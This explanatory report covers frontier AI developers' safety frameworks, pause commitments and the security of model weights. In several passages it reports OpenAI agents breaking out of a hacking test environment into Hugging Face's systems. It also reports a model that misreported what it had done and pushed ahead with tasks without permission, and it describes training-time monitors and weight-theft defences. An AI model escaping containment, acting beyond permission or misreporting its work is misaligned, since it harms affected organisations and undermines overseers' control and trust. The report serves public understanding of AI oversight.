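Google DeepMind mostly relied on existing councils. Under its framework, when a test shows that a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability, the company sends its planned response to these councils for approval. They include the Responsibility and Safety Council and a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

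### What the later bodies are known to have stopped

The clearest case of a later body changing a release is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to launch Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The policy then in force gave that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who allowed the release but changed the terms on which customers received the model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests on gpt-oss the same summer and found no reason to block the model's release. The group's role in OpenAI's more dramatic decisions of 2026 is harder to establish.

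On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the two-week training pause after the Hugging Face hack had covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the company's latest models. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

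Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The Preparedness Framework had committed the company to a pause at the Critical level. The pause is good evidence that a written threshold can stop work inside a company. It is weaker evidence about the review bodies, because OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee in either announcement. Management may have acted on the group's advice or decided before the group met.

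The August changes also gave staff much lower in the company some power to stop work. OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor its models during training and testing. If these systems detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If the teams can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

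Under the earlier boards, work typically went ahead unless somebody senior objected, but with these alerts, doubt alone is supposed to be enough to stop it. This suits dangers that arise during training, when a committee that meets every two weeks would be far too slow. It also depends on staff being willing to interrupt an expensive run in the middle of the night, and OpenAI has not said how often they have interrupted one.

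OpenAI then confirmed on 28 September that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The company's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

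Those faults, like the propaganda OpenAI feared from GPT-2, fall outside the three categories its framework tracked in 2025. The model failed because it behaved worse than the previous one, a test closer to an ordinary quality standard than to a capability threshold. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI said the model had fallen short of its bar for safety. Outsiders could not check where that bar was, or whether a slightly more honest model would have passed.

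Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that a private company should not make it. Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly agreed. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision and wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's thought it peculiar that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

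The comparison with cars is fair but incomplete, because carmakers also answer to regulators who can order a recall. Governments had begun to play a similar role in AI. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 while American officials examined their hacking abilities, and launched them in July after the White House cleared them. OpenAI could not overrule that review in the way that Microsoft had been able to ignore the joint board.

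Companies' internal judgements also differed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. By the end of November, Anthropic had also announced a pause. Its models and security had changed in the meantime, so Anthropic's two positions may be consistent, but outsiders had to take both on trust.

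### Which powers changed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework extended an existing practice of review before release. The joint board already had thresholds by October 2023, and probably earlier. The framework made these thresholds public, tied them to safeguards and gave the directors a written right to reverse management's decisions.

Google DeepMind has also extended its older review, by sending dangerous test results to a council that previously judged projects against general principles.

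Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is probably a new kind of role. Other companies had ethics teams and responsible AI leads, but none is known to have made one named person accountable for a published limit on its models. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause work unless they can explain an alert within 30 minutes also has no documented precedent, and the company introduced it almost three years after its first framework.

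The chief executive's influence has continued. In 2022, Altman could tell directors that the joint board had approved something it had not. Under the 2025 framework, the company's leadership could still reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the directors still relied largely on that leadership to learn what the group had said.

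## Capability thresholds, required safeguards and the promise to pause

Review boards decided case by case what to do about a dangerous result. In its first RSP, Anthropic tried to decide part of this in advance by writing down which abilities would make a model too dangerous, how it would test for them and what it would do if it found them. This is an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place before going on. If-then commitments are the part of the frameworks that people most often call new.

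### Earlier promises to stop or slow down

OpenAI made the best-known early promise in its Charter of April 2018. It feared that the last stage of building AGI would turn into a race with no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that came close to AGI first, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. The Charter's example of when this might apply was "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

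The Charter set a drastic consequence and something like a threshold for it, but no test for whether the threshold had been reached, because nobody knows how to measure another company's chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise also depended entirely on another developer's progress, so OpenAI could have built a very dangerous model of its own without triggering it.

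In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that leading developers might at some point need outside review before training new systems, and might need to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. He wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, but did not propose one. About two weeks later Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, which said that if advanced AI could not be made safe, Anthropic would collect the evidence and warn the world. In a slightly less pessimistic case, the world might halt AI progress while safety research caught up. Anthropic warned that signs of either case might be sudden and hard to spot, but did not name a test for them.

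All three statements described something a developer might do, but none specified a test result that would require it to act. The private thresholds that Microsoft and OpenAI set for their joint safety board came closer, but crossing one led only to a review.

### How the first RSP was supposed to work

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought the other leading models of 2023 probably belonged there too. An ASL-2 model might produce information about biological weapons that a search engine could not find, but not reliably enough to be useful.

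A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm directly caused by an AI model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model counted as ASL-3 even if it needed further work to reach that level, as long as the work would cost less than 1% of what its training had cost. If a model cost $100 million to train, Anthropic had to consider whether a thief could bring it to ASL-3 with just under $1 million. Refusal training was no defence, because a thief could remove it for less than that.

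Anthropic also measured the risk its models added beyond search engines and textbooks, but it excluded other companies' language models from that baseline, so a competitor's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable. This ruled out the argument, which OpenAI had used for GPT-2 and would use again for gpt-oss, that a release was tolerable partly because similar models were already public.

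Anthropic required one set of safeguards before it trained an ASL-3 model and another before anyone used one. The first set was mainly meant to protect the model from theft. The second included red-teaming by world-class experts, who had to fail to get information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expected these requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

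Anthropic relied on the sixfold safety margin in its tests to avoid discovering a dangerous model too late. But in October 2024 it disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to provide that margin. It could not confidently predict the margin with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

If a model triggered a warning and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would turn them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would stop training and investigate. What it did next depended on what it found:

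- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write better tests, revise the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and installed its security measures.
- If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them.
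- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This commitment matters because a company that depends on its next model to pay its current bills cannot pause for long, even if its policy requires one.

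The weak point was that Anthropic itself would judge whether its own test had been too cautious, while an expensive training run was paused. The resulting change to the policy needed the board's approval, which offered some protection, but no approval from outside the company. Anthropic had also left ASL-4 and above undefined, comparing the work to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

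### OpenAI's risk scores and Google DeepMind's critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated every model low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas. In hacking, for example, a "medium" model might make skilled attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks, while a "critical" one could find and exploit unknown flaws in all kinds of software without human help. OpenAI planned to rate each model both without and with safeguards.

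Google DeepMind instead defined critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions.

| | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Hacking; biological weapons; autonomy; AI research |
| Scale | Four scores in each area | One or two critical levels in each area |
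| Example from hacking | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software | Automates opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations |
| Condition for release | A score of medium or lower with safeguards | Suitable safeguards for the level |
| Condition for further development | A score of high or lower with safeguards | Suitable security for the level |
| If safeguards are not ready | Stop work that increases the model's abilities | Put work on hold, or add measures such as more precise tests |

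The word "critical" means different things in Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's documents. A model that could automatically break into badly protected small businesses would reach one of Google DeepMind's critical levels for hacking, but would be far below OpenAI's critical level.

OpenAI's scale was easier to understand, and its rule for release was simple. But the score with safeguards depended on OpenAI's opinion of those safeguards, so the company could lower it without making the model less capable. Google DeepMind's promise was the loosest of the three, because the company could add a more precise test instead of stopping. The first version also did not specify which safeguards went with which critical level.

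OpenAI included a worked example that turned out to resemble the events of 2026. In it, staff find a better way to prompt a model and forecast that the next model will reach "critical" risk in hacking within six months. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive agree, and training stops until safeguards can lower the risk to "high". Safety work on the model can continue during the pause.

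### The biology thresholds of 2025

Anthropic was the first developer to reach one of its own capability thresholds. On 22 May 2025, 20 months after publishing the RSP, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model gave significant help with weapons. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to pause.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed what those safeguards had to achieve. ASL-3 security already did not have to stop some attackers, including highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 2.2 of the RSP extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. That may have been true, but when a company relaxes a requirement the week before it has to comply, people wonder whether it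 could have met the original.

Anthropic had also only partly kept its promise to define the next safety level. In March 2025 it added higher thresholds, including one for models that could greatly help the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources. But, as GovAI points out, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards those models would need.

Two months later, on 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, and treated it as "High" in biology. OpenAI had announced in June that its models were approaching that threshold and described the protections it was preparing. It had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, but applied the rating as a precaution. It trained the agent to refuse more requests, monitored its conversations for dangerous biology and prepared to ban users who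 sought it.

In both cases the company acted because it could not show that its model was below the threshold. This is a sensible way to use a threshold when the safeguards are ready and affordable, but it works less well for warning others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but found its results too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

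### The Astra pause

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 is the closest any company has come to carrying out a promised pause. It followed an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) counts at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered.

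| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | The incident |
| For two weeks after the incident | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models | The incident |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools | It could not rule out "Critical" ability in hacking |
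| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted that run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release | Further tests |

Some Astra training and testing continued throughout because it met the new requirements. On 18 August OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra tasks on hold and was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

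In the new monitoring, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to slower and more powerful systems. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. That is less than a fifth of all the company's computing, but a company would be unlikely to accept it just for appearances.

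By 1 September the evidence about Astra was much stronger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model built a series of exploits that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in browser software, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In one set of tests designed to get past its safeguards, it refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

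OpenAI also ran tests, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, whereas Astra never did. That is encouraging, but a test modelled on one known failure cannot reveal much about failures nobody has seen yet. Four weeks later, OpenAI abandoned a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it went ahead with tasks without permission.

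OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but offer its most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more organisations working on defence. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company declined to name a release date.

### Did the framework cause the pause?

There is a good case that the framework changed how OpenAI handled Astra. OpenAI announced its finding about the model the day after reaching it, in the framework's terms, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools specifically because of the possible Critical rating. It is hard to see why that monitoring would have started on 7 August if the framework had no Critical level.

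But the Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI a separate and very strong reason to take much the same steps. OpenAI later attributed the two-week training pause to the incident, not to Astra's rating. The earliest restrictions also came before the finding and covered frontier models in general. A company whose software has just broken into another firm would probably stop and tighten security with or without a framework. The incident may also have influenced the rating, since staff who had just seen their models escape would be less willing to rule anything out.

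The incident probably caused the general pause, and the framework the additional restrictions on Astra. OpenAI's decision about the large training run cannot be attributed to either alone, because the company cited both on 18 August.

The incident also exposed a gap in the threshold. The framework's strictest rules for development start at Critical, but a less capable model with weak containment had already caused harm. Astra, the first model OpenAI ever rated Critical, was not involved, so the agents that hacked Hugging Face were running on a model below that level. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

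OpenAI had a similar warning that July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. No capability threshold prompted that pause either.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise is also debatable. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August it halted only the work that fell short of its new requirements. OpenAI could reply that "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", or that it had specified the safeguards by the time it let each piece of work continue. Both replies are reasonable, but a reader of the framework in 2025 would probably have expected a broader halt.

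OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it still described an update as future work. In its 2023 worked example, staff had six months' warning, but OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of testing a model that already existed.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. It may be the first such delay in development, but Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release in April for the same reason.

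### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections and moved most of the stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

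Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It said that test results were too ambiguous to persuade others, and that the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It added that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

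If crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, a company also has a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed it. GovAI lists this incentive among Anthropic's arguments for the change. It is a serious objection to any promise to pause when the company making it also judges whether it has crossed the threshold.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word, or of having let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people would be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

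The record supports Karnofsky only in part. The first RSP allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version, in October 2024, to cover situations in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Even then, as GovAI notes, the exception was in a footnote, while Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. Readers of the 2023 policy had good reason to think that ordinary competition would not excuse Anthropic from pausing.

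Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before a pause was required and announced the change openly, so it did not break the promise in the narrow sense. But people valued the promise because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became hard. Withdrawing it once that difficulty became apparent defeats much of its purpose, even if the reasons are good.

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were rather negative at first but became more positive after studying the details. They thought Anthropic was more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks without the promise to pause. They also valued a pause as a signal, since a company that stops selling its product attracts far more attention than one that publishes a worrying report. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

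They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the last option, partly because relying on the exception would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk. They still wanted more unconditional commitments, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. They also worried that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports and goals that came with it.

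That conclusion is persuasive if the only choice was between an honest retreat and a promise Anthropic would not keep, but less so if Anthropic could have kept a smaller promise, such as a fixed three-month pause, that would have harmed its position less.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic has replaced fixed requirements for higher levels with published risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. It calls the goals public but not "hard commitments". One was to build an internal system that found at least as many serious weaknesses in its biology and chemistry filters as all the outsiders it paid to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it set this goal in February, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and completed it on 6 October. A goal like this can lead to real work, but Anthropic chose it, set the deadline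 and judged the result.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, the old policy required an "affirmative case", a written argument that Anthropic had made the risk of the model pursuing its own goals acceptably low. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 kept only a much higher threshold, at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

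The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for its strongest new models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day.

Anthropic reached the higher threshold that autumn. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this on 10 November in a filing for its planned share sale. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. The report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because, under the current policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold if it expects the acceleration but has not yet observed it.

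The 2023 policy would naturally have led to a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and reports that outsiders review. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry: a developer should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe.

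Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. Eadicicco's report gives safety and security as the reason and does not mention a threshold. In April Anthropic had added a sentence to the RSP confirming that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which it could have done without any policy. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay announcing the pause, that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back". In 2023 Anthropic had required itself to hold models back, but by November 2026 it was relying on its own willingness to do so and proposing principles for legislation.

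### OpenAI's changes to its framework

OpenAI has revised its thresholds once and announced a second revision. In April 2025 it removed the low and medium scores, which it said had played no part in practice. It also made the release of a model rated High depend on whether the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published on the AI Lab Watch blog, called the new version clearly better but underspecified. It objected that OpenAI had not said how confident it had to be in its safeguards, which left little to hold the company to. The Astra decision supports this objection, since OpenAI published a refusal rate of 91.5% but no minimum acceptable rate.

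In April 2025 OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a tracked category, saying that the problem needed solutions across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm. The other worked example in the 2023 framework was a model that scored high in persuasion, which OpenAI would have held back until safeguards lowered the score. After the change, that score would no longer have required safeguards or delayed the model's release.

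The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but by 18 August it wanted something broader that would cover training as well as deployment. The first framework had made OpenAI's preparedness team responsible for tests and forecasts. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

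OpenAI appears not to have replaced the framework by early December. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections by stage: isolated test environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and defences against misuse after release. Organising safeguards this way would address the failure at Hugging Face, because containment would no longer depend on correctly estimating how dangerous a model is. It could also make the promise to halt less prominent, depending on what OpenAI writes.

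### What remains of the if-then commitment

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous level defined in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test defined in advance | Sample tasks for self-copying; biology tests still in development | No specific tests | Scores, set beforehand, that suggest a model has reached a level |
| Safeguards required | Detailed for ASL-3 | ASL-3 protections for biology and chemistry; mostly goals and reports elsewhere | Required before release at High; not yet specified at Critical |
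| Pause if safeguards are missing | Promised | Optional | Promised at Critical |
| Effect of competitors | Exception for an extreme emergency | Some stronger measures depend on what others do | May relax safeguards under conditions |

The rule that a model with a defined capability needs stronger safeguards before release is **new**, because no public document from before September 2023 contains it. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied it to biology in 2025, and neither has withdrawn it. The label would change to "extended" if an internal record showed that Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board had required particular safeguards at its thresholds.

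The promise to stop building a model was also new, but it has lasted less well. Anthropic's was in force for 29 months, and the company never had to use it. OpenAI's is still in force and probably caused part of the Astra slowdown, although OpenAI interpreted it narrowly. In December 2025, METR counted eight of twelve developers, including Anthropic, with conditions for halting development. Without Anthropic the count would be seven, if no other developer has changed position.

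Tests have become less fixed. Anthropic wrote five sample tasks and a pass mark into its first policy, but now says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is probably more honest, given how quickly tests become too easy for new models. It also again leaves much of the decision to the company's judgement, as when OpenAI assessed GPT-4.

The thresholds also cover only the dangers that a company has chosen to list. Anthropic's old RSP listed hacking as an ability under assessment but not as a formal category, and GovAI noticed that version 3.0 removed it entirely. Less than two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was too good at hacking, an ability the policy no longer listed.

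## Protecting model weights from theft

Filters, logs and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't affect someone who steals the weights. A thief can also train away the model's refusals.

Stealing a model also costs far less than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while generating about 750 words with such a model cost less than half a cent. To run the stolen model, a thief needs hardware and a description of the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal.

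### How a company guards its weights

Model weights are harder to steal because they are so large. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but the weights of a frontier model can fill terabytes. If a company caps outgoing data at 10 megabytes a second, copying one terabyte takes about 28 hours. At one megabyte a second it takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice the theft.

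A company can protect model weights by keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access to them. It can isolate the machines that hold the weights from its other networks, and give most staff an interface for using the model without reading its weights. Monitoring software can flag unusual transfers. Background checks and insider threat programmes address the risk that employees might steal the weights or help an outsider do so.

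Many security teams also require a second person to approve access. If an attacker has a one in 100 chance of taking over any given employee's account, and the attempts are independent, the chance of taking over both accounts is one in 10,000. In practice the attempts are rarely independent, because the same fake email might fool both people, and a busy colleague might approve every request out of habit.

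A company needs all of these measures because attackers have many ways to steal weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report, counts 38 distinct routes of attack.

### The thin record before September 2023

Before the first RSP, developers published very little about how they protected weights. Most of it was probably ordinary corporate security.

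The fullest statement is Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), posted on 25 July, eight weeks before the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. It recommended "two-party control" for every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying a frontier model. Under this arrangement, nobody has permanent access, and anyone who needs access must give a colleague a business reason and gets it only for a limited time. Anthropic said that major technology companies already used this method widely. It also recommended two existing standards for secure software, which would let people trace a deployed model back to the company that built it. Anthropic was still putting these practices in place, so the post does not show that they were working by September.

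Four days before that post, Anthropic and other companies had made their voluntary commitments at the White House. In its first RSP, Anthropic (2023) restated its security promises to treat weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it and set up a programme for detecting insider threats. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Meta made the same promise about access to its unreleased frontier models.

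Anthropic added almost nothing when it answered the British government's questions about weight security. Its *Security controls including securing model weights* consists of a few general sentences and a reference to a blog post.

Neither companies' silence about their defences nor the absence of reported break-ins shows how strong security was. Companies have good reason to hide their defences from attackers, and they may fail to notice a theft or keep quiet about it. The LLaMA leak is also weak evidence of how well companies guarded against break-ins, because Meta had given out the copies itself.

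RAND's report is the best evidence of what companies were actually doing, although it came out the year after the first RSP. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report listed several urgent measures, including keeping weights on fewer systems, giving fewer people access and running insider threat programmes. Frontier developers had not yet fully implemented these measures, even though the White House commitments already covered the last two. RAND did not say which companies were behind, so its finding may not apply equally to all of them.

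### RAND's scale and Google DeepMind's levels

RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attack that a system at each level could probably stop:

1. attempts by amateurs;
2. opportunistic attacks by professionals;
3. attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. standard operations by leading state hackers;
5. top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers.

Developers could not achieve Level 5 security in 2024 for any model connected to the internet, and RAND thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install.

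Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* set out its own five levels in May 2024 and matched four of them to RAND's.

| Google DeepMind level | Main measures | Approximate RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Multi-factor login, basic access controls, secure software standards and red-team tests | None given |
| 1 | Limited access to the most valuable models; development models kept apart from production models | 3 |
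| 2 | Nobody outside the core research team can reach raw weights alone, with exceptions for business need | 3 to 4 |
| 3 | Developers can reach models only through hardened workstations with extra logging | 4 |
| 4 | People generally cannot reach the weights at all, and special hardware protects them during use | 5 |

Google described level 0 as the "status quo" and industry-standard practice, which makes it a **continued** practice by definition. Google's own security may have been higher, since the document did not disclose which level its models had. The higher levels were at first only a list of options.

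### Anthropic's two security standards

When Anthropic wrote its first RSP, it consulted the RAND researchers who were still preparing their report. The policy's ASL-2 security standard was meant to stop opportunistic attackers, which puts it close to RAND's level 2. It called for reviews of suppliers, visitor logs, security training, an insider risk programme and separation between systems. Anthropic said its security commitments included everything it had promised at the White House and more, so most of the ASL-2 security standard also carried over from earlier commitments.

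ASL-3 security had to be strong enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to succeed and states could do so only at significant expense. This standard extended earlier practice because a model's abilities now determined when Anthropic needed better security, and training had to stop if that security was missing. Later versions of the policy could also require Anthropic to delete a model's weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required this if the company could not secure a model that needed ASL-3, even with temporary measures.

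When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it described more than 100 new security controls. Employees who need access to weights must now use a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic was already introducing two-party control in July 2023, before the first RSP made approval by more than one person part of ASL-3.

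Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. It described this measure as more unusual and experimental than its other measures, and the first version as preliminary. No developer is known to have described such a limit before September 2023, so the measure is probably **new**, but that label could easily be wrong because so few early records exist.

The standard also included Anthropic's estimate that it would need 5–10% of its employees in security or related jobs. It reported 5.2%, which barely meets the target, and "related" is open to interpretation. Anthropic acknowledged that its controls still had exceptions and ways around them, which it was working to reduce. Auditors had examined an early design and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic's account did not list them.

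### The insider exception in version 2.2

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, six weeks after the previous version, set out in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), took effect.

| Attacker | September 2023 | March 2025 | 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals, terrorists and corporate spies | Unlikely to succeed | Highly protected against | Highly protected against |
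| States | Can succeed only at significant expense | Covered only if they attack broadly, without targeting Anthropic | Same as March |
| Employees | Approval by more than one person; tests for insider threats | Most insider risk covered, except highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Covered only if they have no access to systems that process weights |

The first and largest reduction concerned state hackers. The 2023 policy had promised to make theft expensive for them, but version 2.1 already excluded those who specifically targeted Anthropic.

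In May, version 2.2 excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the standard, oddly defining the term by access rather than skill. An engineer who could request an hour's access to the right machines would be "sophisticated", however careless, while an accountant who was a brilliant hacker would be "basic". The standard therefore no longer covered the people with the easiest route to the weights.

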